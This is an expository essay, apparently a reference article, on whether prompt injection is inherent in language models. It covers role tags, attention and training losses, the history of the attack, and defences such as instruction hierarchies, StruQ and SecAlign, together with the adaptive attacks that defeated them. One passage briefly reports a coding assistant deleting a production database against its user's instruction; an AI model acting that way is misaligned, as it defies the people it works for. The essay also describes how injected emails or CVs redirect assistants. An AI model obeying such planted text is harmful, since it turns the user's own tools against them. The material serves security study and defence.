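# Are semantic vulnerabilities inherent in how language models process instructions and data?

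## How a language model receives instructions and data

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Chat assistants, search tools and software agents run on such models, and people instruct them in ordinary language. A developer describes what the assistant is for, and a user types a request. The material the assistant works on, such as a contract, web page or email, is also ordinary language and reaches the model in the same input. Wording in that material can therefore change what the assistant does, even when the person who wrote it has no authority over the assistant. This is a semantic vulnerability, one that an attacker exploits through the meaning or wording of text rather than a fault in program code.

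Some researchers think the weakness is inherent in how these models work. Others expect better training or a different architecture to remove it, and still others would rather build the surrounding software so that a successful attack can do little harm. Much of this disagreement is about the models' mechanics, which a single request is enough to introduce.

### From the screen to the model

A user asks the assistant in an email program to summarize the latest message from a colleague, Dana. The user sees the request in one box on the screen and Dana's message in another, but doesn't see the developer's standing instructions to the assistant. The model receives all three as one string of text, which software puts together.

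The string opens with the system prompt, in which the developer describes the assistant's job and its tools, such as searching the mailbox and sending replies. The user's request comes next. The model responds with a tool call, a line of text in an agreed format that the surrounding software recognises and carries out. Here the software fetches Dana's message, adds it to the end of the string, and runs the model again on the whole string. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) stress in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that the model has only this string and its weights, the numbers fixed by training, to work from. If an earlier turn is deleted from the string, the model has no record of that exchange.

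The software puts a role tag before each part to keep the parts separate. A role tag is a reserved marker that indicates whether the text after it comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye and colleagues write that the user tag marks a human request that the model should treat as an instruction, while the tool tag marks outside data that the model should not treat as instructions. Users of a hosted service cannot forge a tag by typing it, because the provider's software converts the typed characters into ordinary text. Dana's email therefore arrives under a tag that marks it as data.

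A tokeniser then cuts the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an integer. The developer Willison (2025) emphasises this step in *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts, writing that any difference between instructions and user input is "flattened down to that sequence of integers". The role tags become integers too. In one OpenAI vocabulary, the marker that opens a message is number 100264. The tokeniser never produces that number from ordinary text, but the model processes it with the same arithmetic as any other number.

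Next, the model looks up each integer in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. This vector is the token's embedding. At this stage the word "forward" has the same embedding in the system prompt as in Dana's email. What separates the two occurrences, apart from their position, has to come from the surrounding text, and the operation that brings it in is attention. For the token at position $i$, an attention layer computes a weight on every position $j$ up to and including $i$:

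$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_i$ (the query) and $k_j$ (the key) are vectors that the layer computes from the current contents of positions $i$ and $j$, using matrices learned in training, and $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The layer also computes a value vector at each position and uses the sum of these vectors, scaled by the weights, to update position $i$. Large models repeat this over dozens of layers, each running many such computations in parallel.

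The formula has no term for who wrote token $j$, so authorship can matter only if training has produced queries, keys and values that respond to the tags. Because an exponential is never zero, standard attention gives every token of Dana's email some weight, however small. Training could in principle still leave the email's commands with no practical effect. Setting those attention weights to zero would not be a solution, because a summary that the email did not influence would be useless. The developer wants the email to determine what the summary contains, but not whether the assistant summarises, forwards or deletes. If a model makes this distinction, it does so through its learned parameters.

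The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the string, and repeats the process. This process generates the text of both the summary and any tool calls, so a misreading can cause an assistant with tools to send an email.

### How a text predictor came to follow orders

In pretraining, developers adjust a model's weights so that it gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next, across an enormous collection of text. This makes the model good at continuing documents, but does not by itself make it follow instructions. Ye and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which around 2020 might have answered a question about one plus one with another question about two plus two, since lists of questions are common in its training text.

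Instruction tuning is the further training that turns such a model into one that complies. Developers collect requests together with good responses, and adjust the weights to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the input with its tags and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the good response. The sum runs over the response only. The model gets no penalty for failing to predict the user's words or the contents of a tool result; it learns to use them in predicting what follows. A second stage usually comes after this, in which people or automatic checks score the model's own responses and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

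A language model tends to follow instructions because its training examples taught it to, not because any code makes it obey text after a user tag and ignore commands after a tool tag. In the simplest tuning data, the model should carry out every request, so nothing in the data distinguishes text that looks like a request from text that comes from someone entitled to make one. Developers have since added training in which the correct response is not to follow a command in tool text. The main empirical question about these models is how well that training works.

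The tags grew out of an improvised prompt format. Users of the early models found that they could get a conversation by writing the prompt as a script, with labels for the human and the assistant, and letting the model write the assistant's next line. Thomas (2025), in *Why smart instruction-following makes prompt injection easier*, calls this the "transcript hack" and reports that it made models work as chatbots without any fine-tuning for chat. It worked because the pretraining text contained plenty of dialogue. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, software added the labels and users could no longer change them.

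In early March 2023, OpenAI published the format behind this, Chat Markup Language (ChatML), alongside the programming interface for ChatGPT. *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* (Rickard, 2023) described its syntax at the time of the launch. The GitHub user edwardzjl preserved a copy of OpenAI's short document in *openai's chat markup language* (2023). In it, OpenAI describes the format as a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve injections", because the model can now distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had so far trained on only a few system messages, so its models gave much more weight to examples in user messages.

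Developers who used the new interface sent a list of separate messages, but the model still received a single sequence of tokens. OpenAI's announcement, which Keshwani reproduces in notes on chat templates, explains that the software renders the list into that sequence. ChatML became a common pattern. PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* documentation describes it as the default template for models from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, and Liquid AI's *chat template* page describes a ChatML-like layout for that company's LFM2 models.

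Developers later added a tool tag, which at first carried the results of simple function calls and now carries everything an agent reads from outside, and a reasoning tag, which gives models a scratchpad. OpenAI (2024) noted that language models can continue any input, but that it had fine-tuned its own models on inputs in a set format. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI supplies software that converts system and developer messages into tokens. The Chinese translation of the guide, *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, lists five roles from highest to lowest priority when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Dana's email, as tool output, has the lowest priority. OpenAI trained the models to follow this order, but only experiments can show whether a model judges authority by the tag or by the style of the writing.

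### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Suppose Dana's email contains a sentence asking the assistant to send other messages from the mailbox to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the sender has carried out a prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone without authority places text in a model's input and the model acts on it as an instruction. This injection is indirect because the text arrived in outside content. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. For example, a user of a translation service might type text that makes the model do a different task, even though the user is entitled to a translation but not to change the task the developer set.

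Direct prompt injection became known first. Preamble, a security company, reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and published its report on 22 September, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). The flaw was already public by then. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), an outside account, gives the same order of events, with Jon Cefalu of Preamble reporting the flaw in May and Riley Goodside making it public in September.

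Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence that contained a different instruction, and GPT-3 followed that instruction instead, even after he added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. A day later, on 12 September, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. (The phrase had already appeared on Twitter in May.) He explained that the trick mattered because companies were building products by joining their own prompt to whatever a stranger typed. Three days after his post, a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot on GPT-3, and members of the public soon got it to reveal its instructions. That November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published *Ignore Previous Prompt*, an early academic study of attacks that replace an application's goal or extract its hidden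 prompt.

In all these cases the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) dropped that assumption and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". An attacker can leave text on a web page for a search to retrieve, send it by email, or hide it in a code repository that a programming assistant draws on. The researchers tried such attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion engines and on applications they had built themselves. In one case, a browser's chat sidebar acted on text on the open page that the reader could not see. They also described an email assistant that reads an injected message and sends it to other assistants, so that the text spreads like a computer worm. These qualitative demonstrations show that the attacks could work on products in use in 2023, but they don't measure how often the attacks succeed.

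A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Reports of jailbreaks multiplied shortly after ChatGPT's release. According to Greshake and colleagues, users typically set up a fictional situation in which the chatbot has no restrictions.

Writers have often used "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) had considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection until an exchange on X changed his mind. A month later, Willison (2024) complained of the confusion in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He distinguishes the attacks by their target. Jailbreaking subverts the safety filters in the model, while prompt injection subverts an application that combines trusted and untrusted text. Under his definition, an attack is prompt injection only if the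 application combines the two. Maxime reproduces Willison's definitions in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) instead distinguishes the attacks by what they disguise. A jailbreak presents a harmful request as harmless, and an injection presents user input as a system-level instruction.

The clearest practical difference between a jailbreak and an indirect injection is who attacks whom. The user writes a jailbreak, and the model correctly treats the text as coming from the user, so even perfect knowledge of sources would not expose the attack. In an indirect injection, the user is normally the victim, and the model has failed to act on where the text came from. The two can occur together, as when an email contains both an injected command and a jailbreak.

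Both count as semantic vulnerabilities because every program involved runs as its programmers wrote it. By contrast, if the software failed to neutralise a role tag that an attacker had typed, the attacker could forge a real system message. OpenAI's ChatML document warns of this danger where developers assemble the prompt as raw text. A programmer could fix this flaw by correcting the code that builds the prompt, but no such correction is available when the email contains only English sentences.

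### Three meanings of "inherent"

People who call these weaknesses inherent make claims of very different strength, and each leaves a different remedy open.

The most modest claim is that the weakness is inherent in today's models. As currently built and trained, these models do not reliably keep instructions and data apart, and the people who deploy them cannot fix this through configuration. Schulhoff attributes prompt injection to "current architectures". Willison first hoped for an interface that would take the instruction and the data as separate parameters, but in April 2023 he added that this looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on the current architecture of language models. These statements are about current models, and a better model could make them out of date.

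A stronger claim is that the weakness is inherent in any model that reads everything through one channel, however well its developers train it. The usual argument is that all text is flattened into one row of integers. That alone doesn't establish the claim, because role tags survive the flattening as integers that an attacker cannot type if the software works correctly. The sequence therefore still holds information about provenance (where a piece of text came from, and so what authority it has), although nothing in the sequence compels the model to use it. Anyone who believes that training can make a model use this information reliably has no reason to accept the one-channel claim. The claim, if accepted, is a reason to want a model with a real second channel, which a second box in the interface may not provide. OpenAI already had a GPT-3 model in 2022 that took "instruction" and "input"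 separately, and Willison noted that injections in the input still worked.

The broadest claim is that the weakness is inherent in any system that acts on natural language, including people. A short commentary on Willison's first posts, also titled *Prompt Injection Attacks Against GPT-3*, likened the attacks to social engineering, in which an attacker talks a person, such as a call-centre worker, into a breach of security. In October 2023 Willison argued that models are gullible and must remain so because their usefulness depends on following instructions. For example, if the email assistant's user writes "please sort out whatever Dana needs", Dana's requests become part of the job, and a correct label on her email does not determine which of them the assistant should carry out. Even if the user only asks for a summary, a false statement in the email will alter it without giving a command.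 A second channel would not change this, because the user wants the email to affect what the assistant does.

A weakness of everything that acts on language would also affect one-channel models, including those now in use, but a weakness found in current models may not extend to the wider groups. A high attack success rate (the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal) against this year's models therefore supports the claim about current models but provides little evidence for the two broader claims. A low rate would not refute the broader claims either, since a weakness can be inherent and still hard to exploit. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in October 2025 that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem", in a statement that Willison quotes, but this does not commit him to any of the three claims.

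## The view that the weakness is built into the model

Many of the people who think the weakness is built into language models work in computer security, where similar faults have appeared before. Telephone exchanges, databases and web browsers have all treated content as commands. Engineers completely fixed some of these faults, but the pessimists argue that the fixes relied on something a language model doesn't have.

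David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes a careful version of this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. He writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between the instructions and the data in a prompt. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. He reports that colleagues with a background in web security tend to assume this is SQL injection in a new setting, which he thinks is dangerous because it leads them to expect the same fix to work.

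### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose an email program has a box for searching by sender, and its programmer builds the command by joining strings:

```
"SELECT * FROM messages WHERE sender = '" + name + "'"
```

If the user types Dana, the database receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM messages WHERE sender = 'Dana'
```

If the user types O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the quotation early, and the database reads the remaining letters as part of the command and reports an error. An attacker can deliberately close the quotation with an apostrophe and then add a condition that is true of every row, so that the database returns every message in the table. The database has worked correctly, because the string it received was a command to return everything.

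The same query with a parameter looks like this:

```
SELECT * FROM messages WHERE sender = ?
```

The program sends the name separately. The database first parses the command with the question mark standing for an unknown value. By then the command can only compare the sender column with one value and return the matching rows. The database then uses the name as that value and never parses it as SQL, so an apostrophe is just a character to compare. If someone types an entire SQL command into the box, the database looks for a sender with that name and finds none.

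Query parameters protect against SQL injection whatever string a user types, including strings no attacker has thought of yet, and a programmer can see this from how the database works. Willison (2025) describes systems that use parameters as 100 per cent protected, and says that if he makes a mistake in applying them, he can fix it and restore full protection. David C writes that SQL injection, which is nearly thirty years old, peaked around 2010, after developers had connected a great many websites to unprotected databases, and that better defaults have since made it rare.

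The email assistant's software also fills in a template, but nothing parses the user's request and sets the task beforehand. The model determines its task and processes the email in the same computation.

A prompt also has no formal syntax for a programmer to correct. A software engineer who posts as glyph made this argument in September 2022, and *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* quotes it (Willison, 2022). Older injection attacks can be fixed because they rely on a programmer's syntax error, which can be corrected. In SQL, only a few characters can end a quotation, but English has no list of words that turn a statement into a command. A polite question can act as a command, and so can a note about company procedure or a remark that somebody is waiting for a file.

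### Commands on the voice line

In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, an essay of May 2024, the security writer Bruce Schneier compares the weakness in language models to one in the telephone network. In the 1960s, anyone who played a tone of 2,600 hertz into an AT&T pay phone could make calls without paying, because the commands to the telephone switch travelled along the same path as the callers' voices. AT&T could change the tones, make them more complicated or try to keep them secret, but each change stopped only one trick, and callers could always imitate the new commands. Signaling System 7, a redesign of the network that became a standard in the 1980s, fixed the problem by sending the commands on a separate channel, so that tones played by callers no longer had any effect.

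Schneier thinks language models have the same weakness as the old telephone network, but in a worse form. A telephone switch didn't have to interpret the conversations it carried, so engineers could take the commands off the voice line without affecting callers, but an email assistant has to interpret the emails it handles. Schneier writes that data affects the code in a language model, and that this gives the model much of its power but also makes prompt injection possible.

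Part of Schneier's argument conflates training data, which changes a model's weights, with the text a finished model reads, which doesn't. His observation shows why nobody can simply cut the data off from the model, but it doesn't settle whether a model can let Dana's email influence the summary without letting it determine the task.

### The confused deputy

David C thinks security engineers would do better to drop the comparison with code injection and treat the model as a confused deputy. This is an older term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. In the textbook case, a compiler on a shared computer has permission to write to the operator's billing records and lets each user name a file for its debugging output. A user who isn't allowed to change the billing records names the billing file, and the compiler overwrites it.

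The compiler used its operator's authority when it should have used the user's. A programmer can fix that because the compiler can always identify which file name came from the user and open that file with only the user's permissions.

The email assistant is also a deputy. It has the user's permission to read and send mail, but Dana does not. Suppose her email leads the model to write a tool call that forwards some messages. The surrounding software receives a line of text naming a tool, some messages and an address, and the line would be the same if the user had asked for the forwarding. Applying the compiler's repair would require identifying whose words produced the call, but every token in the input string, the user's as well as Dana's, had some part in producing it.

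David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He argues that nobody can fix this weakness the way a programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy, and that designers should instead aim to make attacks less likely and less harmful. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. The problem he describes is tracing authority through the model, so the surrounding software can still forbid certain tool calls outright.

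### OWASP and the record of incidents

*State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* gives a similar diagnosis for agents, which are assistants that use tools to carry out a series of steps. It comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of the most serious software risks. Help Net Security's news account *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (June 2026) reports that OWASP connects prompt injection with six of the ten categories in its list of risks for agentic applications. The account attributes the problem to the architecture, in which commands and data share a single stream of tokens with no reliable way to mark which is which. Role tags do mark the tokens, but it's uncertain whether the model will act on the marks.

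OWASP's new edition lists published software flaws, vendors' advisories and breaches for nearly every category of risk, whereas the previous year's described threats that seemed plausible. This is good evidence that agents are insecure in practice, but only some of it concerns the mixing of instructions and data in a single stream of tokens. In March 2026, a compromised version of LiteLLM, a component that many agent frameworks use, was on a public package index for three hours, during which there were nearly 47,000 downloads. According to Help Net Security, the attacking bot got in by stealing the credential used to publish the package, so the theft did not depend on a model mistaking data for an instruction. In 2025, with no attacker involved, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database after its user had told it to change nothing.

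In August 2026 OWASP again ranked prompt injection first in a separate list of risks for applications built on language models. SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* (2026) notes that the number of recorded incidents was relatively low. The ranking reflects a community's judgement of danger more than a count of attacks.

### What next-token prediction leaves open

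The diagnosis is based on David C's claim that, at the lowest level of a model, "there is only ever 'next token'", with no distinction between data and instructions.

That accurately describes what goes into a model and what comes out, but not what happens in between. A short, ordinary program could also receive the email assistant's string as a row of integers and return one token at a time. Suppose it finds the reserved integer that opens the tool section, counts the words up to the reserved integer that closes it, and writes out the count. Dana can change the number by writing a longer email, but nothing she writes can make the program do anything else. The program would be useless as an assistant, but it keeps instructions and data perfectly separate while reading a single stream and producing only next tokens. The fact that a language model also works this way therefore doesn't show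 that it can't keep them separate.

Databases can also keep commands and data apart within a single stream. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can receive a parameterised command and its value over one connection as one run of bytes, with the value's length stated before it. Computer memory holds programs and data as the same kind of bits, and processors have a "no-execute" marking for regions they must not run as code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, cites both this marking and parameterised queries. David C objects that defences for language models try to "overlay" a distinction on a technology that inherently lacks it. The same was true of memory, where the overlay works because engineers built the hardware to enforce the marking.

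Next-token prediction may even teach a model about sources, because a model has to keep track of who is speaking to continue the script of a play. The first improvised chatbots depended on that ability.

What survives of the argument is a point about guarantees. Let $s$ be the system prompt, $u$ the user's request for a summary, and $d$ the text of the email. The developer wants

$$\max_{d} P(\text{forward} \mid s, u, d) \le \varepsilon$$

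for some tiny $\varepsilon$. In words, whatever the email contains, there is almost no chance that the assistant forwards mail when the user has asked only for a summary. The parameterised query meets the corresponding requirement with $\varepsilon = 0$, and its design shows why. In a language model the probability depends on billions of learned numbers, and in practice the developer tries some emails and counts the failures. The count gives an average over the emails tried, while an attacker is looking for the maximum. Willison called this the problem of provability in 2022. However many automated tests he wrote, he could never be certain that no user would find a phrasing he hadn't predicted, and each new version of the model would force him to start again.

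A low average success rate is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. According to an article in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, the same injection may fail 99 times and succeed on the hundredth. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in 300.

Recent results are much better than that. In June 2026, in a post tagged “prompt-injection”, Willison described a public challenge to extract a secret by email from an assistant running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. None of about 6,000 attempts succeeded. If those attempts were a random sample of the attacks the assistant will face, its true failure rate would very probably be below 0.05 per cent. But the participants tried only the attacks they could think of, and a more skilled attacker might do better. Willison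 accepts that training appears to have made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying a system in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

### How much each writer claims

David C calls the model an "inherently confusable" deputy, which is accurate only if the weakness affects any model that reads everything through one channel. If training could make such a model respect its tags reliably, developers could repair this deputy as they can others. For most of the article he is cautious about the future, writing that it is "very possible" that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. The passage on the deputy is the only place where he says flatly that the risk can't be mitigated, and he introduces that claim as something he would argue. His practical advice would be sound even if only today's models were confusable.

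Schneier's 2024 essay also depends on the claim that data and commands share one channel. He writes that the system will be vulnerable as long as the two are mixed. But he expects a researcher to find a way to separate them one day, so he doesn't think the weakness extends to everything that acts on language.

Schneier sounds more certain in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, which he wrote with Barath Raghavan and posted on his own blog in January 2026. They call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but in the next paragraph they write that science doesn't know how much of the problem is inherent in the way these models work and how much comes from deficiencies in training. Models' overconfidence and eagerness to please, for instance, result from training choices. They also say that nobody knows whether a model with one channel for commands and untrusted input could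 be immune. The passage about what science doesn't know is more careful, and it supports a claim about present models only.

A month later, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) kept to that narrower claim in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, writing that nobody can fix prompt injection "in current LLM technology". They also wrote that the model processes a malicious instruction in a document with the same authority as a system command. Equal authority doesn't follow from the lack of an architectural boundary, because developers train models to give system messages more weight.

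Willison makes separate claims about security and gullibility. On security, he has mostly said that he knows of no reliable fix, which is a claim about existing models. He hoped early on for separate inputs, but he wanted formal research showing that they could work. His remarks on gullibility go further and come close to the broadest claim. In RedMonk's *Simon Willison on Industry’s Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, an interview from about fourteen months after he named the attack, he gives the example of a web page that describes someone as an expert in time travel. A model may simply repeat that description.

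He has also overstated other people's evidence. In June 2026 he wrote that the work of Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell on role tags confirms that it is "not possible" for models to distinguish their own privileged text from a user's. In the passage he quotes, they write only that defence will remain a game of whack-a-mole unless models achieve genuine role perception.

OWASP's position, as Help Net Security reports it, depends only on the claim about current models. So does the position of Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for the security company Pillar Security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reports that he called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem. His advice applies until models, and the software that runs them, can enforce firm separations of privilege, so he leaves open the possibility that they may one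 day do so.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the firmest prediction, which is that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. The researchers offer this as a conjecture based on past attacks, not as a formal proof. Attackers repeatedly broke defences of this kind in image-recognition models, and have since broken them in language models without much more effort. That record is a good reason to distrust any new defence of this kind until attackers have seriously tried to break it, but it covers only defences that people have already built, so it cannot establish that every future one will fail.

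## The view that training and architecture can remove it

When prompt injection became public in 2022, nobody had built a language model to resist it. GPT-3 had no role tags then, so it would have been easy to hijack whether or not language models inherently confuse instructions with data. Its failures are therefore little evidence of how a model built to resist injection would perform.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) calls standard instruction tuning a "core contributor" to the weakness. If training helped create the weakness, different training might remove it, perhaps combined with changes to the architecture. Researchers have tried this in several ways. The resulting models resist attacks written in advance very well but do worse when the attacker can adapt.

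### A label the attacker cannot write

The email assistant's software fetches Dana's message itself, so it can label the message as outside data without judging whether the wording looks suspicious. In StruQ, a program takes the prompt and the data as separate inputs, puts reserved tokens between them, and deletes anything in the data that could imitate those tokens before passing the result to the model. Dana can write anything inside the data section, but she can't end that section or start a new one.

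The model therefore gets a reliable label showing where each piece of text came from. The email assistant only has to learn to follow commands in some sections and not in others, which is easier than a spam filter's job of guessing a stranger's intentions from the stranger's own words. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the remaining challenge as making such labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative".

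### Training a model to rank its sources

OpenAI first tried ranking roles by privilege. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared existing models to an operating system in which every program runs with full privileges, and proposed that a model should follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic conflicts, using example responses and then human feedback. OpenAI later used the method in GPT-4o mini.

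OpenAI's researchers returned to the problem in March 2026. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy exactly. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and let $C_i$ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role $i$, counting down from system through developer and user to tool. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if this set is not empty} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

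If the system prompt forbids sending mail to outside addresses and Dana's email contains a request to do so, no response satisfies both, and the model should ignore the request. If nobody has forbidden forwarding, however, a response that summarises the email and also forwards some messages satisfies every role, so under the formula the assistant should do both. A ranking of this kind only resolves conflicts between instructions, so it is less strict than instruction-data separation, under which nothing in the email counts as a command.

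To train the behaviour, Guo and colleagues wrote tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, in which the privileged instruction is easy to obey and a short program can check the result. A second model, with its safety training removed, writes a lower-priority message meant to make the model in training break the rule. It tries the message on that model and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then answers the final version several times, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that pass the check more likely. In some tasks, the system prompt includes a password that it describes as not confidential, and a refusal counts as a failure. When the researchers left those tasks out, the model's average score on tests of needless refusal fell from 95 to 83 per cent.

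They applied this training to GPT-5 Mini. On a fixed internal set of injection attacks against agents, the share of cases the model handled correctly rose from 44 to 100 per cent. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, it rose only from 88 to 91 per cent. Scores on hard science and mathematics questions held steady, but the model's win rate in chat against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71 to 66 per cent, and a measure of users' preferences also dropped.

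The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attacks as they went, with a bounty for success. These testers succeeded in 36.2 per cent of their tasks against the original model and 11.7 per cent against the retrained one, even though they made more attempts per task on the retrained model (about 52, against 33). Adding a second copy of the model to check each response for violations lowered the rate to 7.1 per cent. The tasks came from the same family as the training tasks, so the results show how well the model follows a rule under pressure more than how an email agent would fare. Guo and colleagues also trained another model to attack the retrained one, and the attacker's success rate kept rising as its training continued.

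*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) suggests that models already contain much of what they need to follow the ranking. Its method requires no training. It finds the places in a model where lower-priority text outweighs privileged text, then scales the stored value vectors up for the privileged text and down for the lower-priority text. On controlled conflicts between roles, models of 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the higher-priority constraint less than 18 per cent of the time without the edit and up to 92 per cent with it. The models could evidently follow the privileged instruction once it carried enough weight, but the method has to identify the privileged text for them, so the result doesn't show that they had recognised it themselves.

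### Training on planted instructions

Chen and colleagues at Berkeley wanted a model that follows no instructions from the data section. Their method, StruQ, trains the model with the standard instruction-tuning loss on a mix of ordinary examples and attacked ones, in which the data contains an extra instruction and the correct response ignores it.

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on Llama and Mistral models with at least 15 kinds of attack, counting an attack as successful if the response obeyed the planted instruction. Every handwritten attack succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time, and the models' general usefulness barely changed. Attacks that search for effective wording succeeded more often. On Llama, StruQ reduced the success rate of a method in which one language model writes and refines the injection from 97 to 9 per cent. It reduced the success rate of Greedy Coordinate Gradient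 (GCG), which uses the target model's weights to choose a string of tokens, from the same level to only 58 per cent. Chen and colleagues had argued that a model trained not to look for instructions in data would be immune to injection, but they describe StruQ as not yet fully secure.

In a follow-up, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace the failure to the loss. StruQ shows the model a good response but never a bad one, and a language model has countless ways to respond. SecAlign therefore gives it pairs. For the email assistant, $y_w$ would be a summary and $y_l$ would be a response that carries out the planted command. Training then reduces

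$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the input with the planted command, $p_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from $p_0$. The loss falls as the good response gains probability relative to the bad one. Nobody has to label the pairs by hand, because the researchers know which instruction they planted.

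Across five models, handwritten attacks never succeeded against SecAlign, and optimised ones mostly succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. The models again lost little usefulness. The training had included only two simple kinds of attack, so the resistance carried over to kinds the models had not been trained on. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), from the same team, scales the method up to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and describes two refinements. The training examples place the planted instruction at a random position in the data, and they use the model's own earlier outputs as the good and bad responses so that training changes as little as possible besides the security behaviour.

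These results did not hold up against stronger attackers. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports breaking defences of this type with attacks designed around the model's architecture. In October 2026 a different group, Shilov, Yang and colleagues, retested SecAlign in *Heads of Security*, which presents a rival method. They used an attack called RL-Hammer, which trains a small language model by reinforcement learning to rewrite the attacker's goal as an injection, rewarding it whenever the target follows the injection. The best attacker model succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model in 82 of 100 test cases it had not trained on.

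The retest also showed a drawback that had not shown up in the original evaluations. Developers often put a few worked examples in a prompt before the real question. With one worked example, the undefended Llama model solved 93.7 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, while the SecAlign version, which often answered the example instead of the question, solved 2 per cent.

A user once asked the SecAlign model to suggest a title for a video and supplied a description as data. The user's next message, correctly tagged as a user instruction, asked how two programming languages differ. The model treated this message as data and suggested video titles about programming languages. In SecAlign's training examples, the trusted instruction always came before the planted one. A model could do well on those examples by obeying whichever instruction came first, without learning anything about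 where instructions come from. Shilov and colleagues also think SecAlign learned a shortcut from its narrow data, though they say more varied training might well prevent this.

### Giving each role its own vectors

Role tags mark only the boundaries between sections, and some researchers would rather mark every token. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, train one additional vector for each role and add it to every token from that role:

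$$e_j = E_{\text{token}}[t_j] + E_{\text{role}}[h_j]$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$ and $h_j$ is its role, which the software supplies. All data tokens therefore shift by the same amount in the same direction.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the vectors of data tokens instead. Suppose that embeddings had only two entries and that "forward" was (3, 1). In an instruction, the model receives (3, 1). In data, it receives the same vector turned by 90 degrees:

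$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

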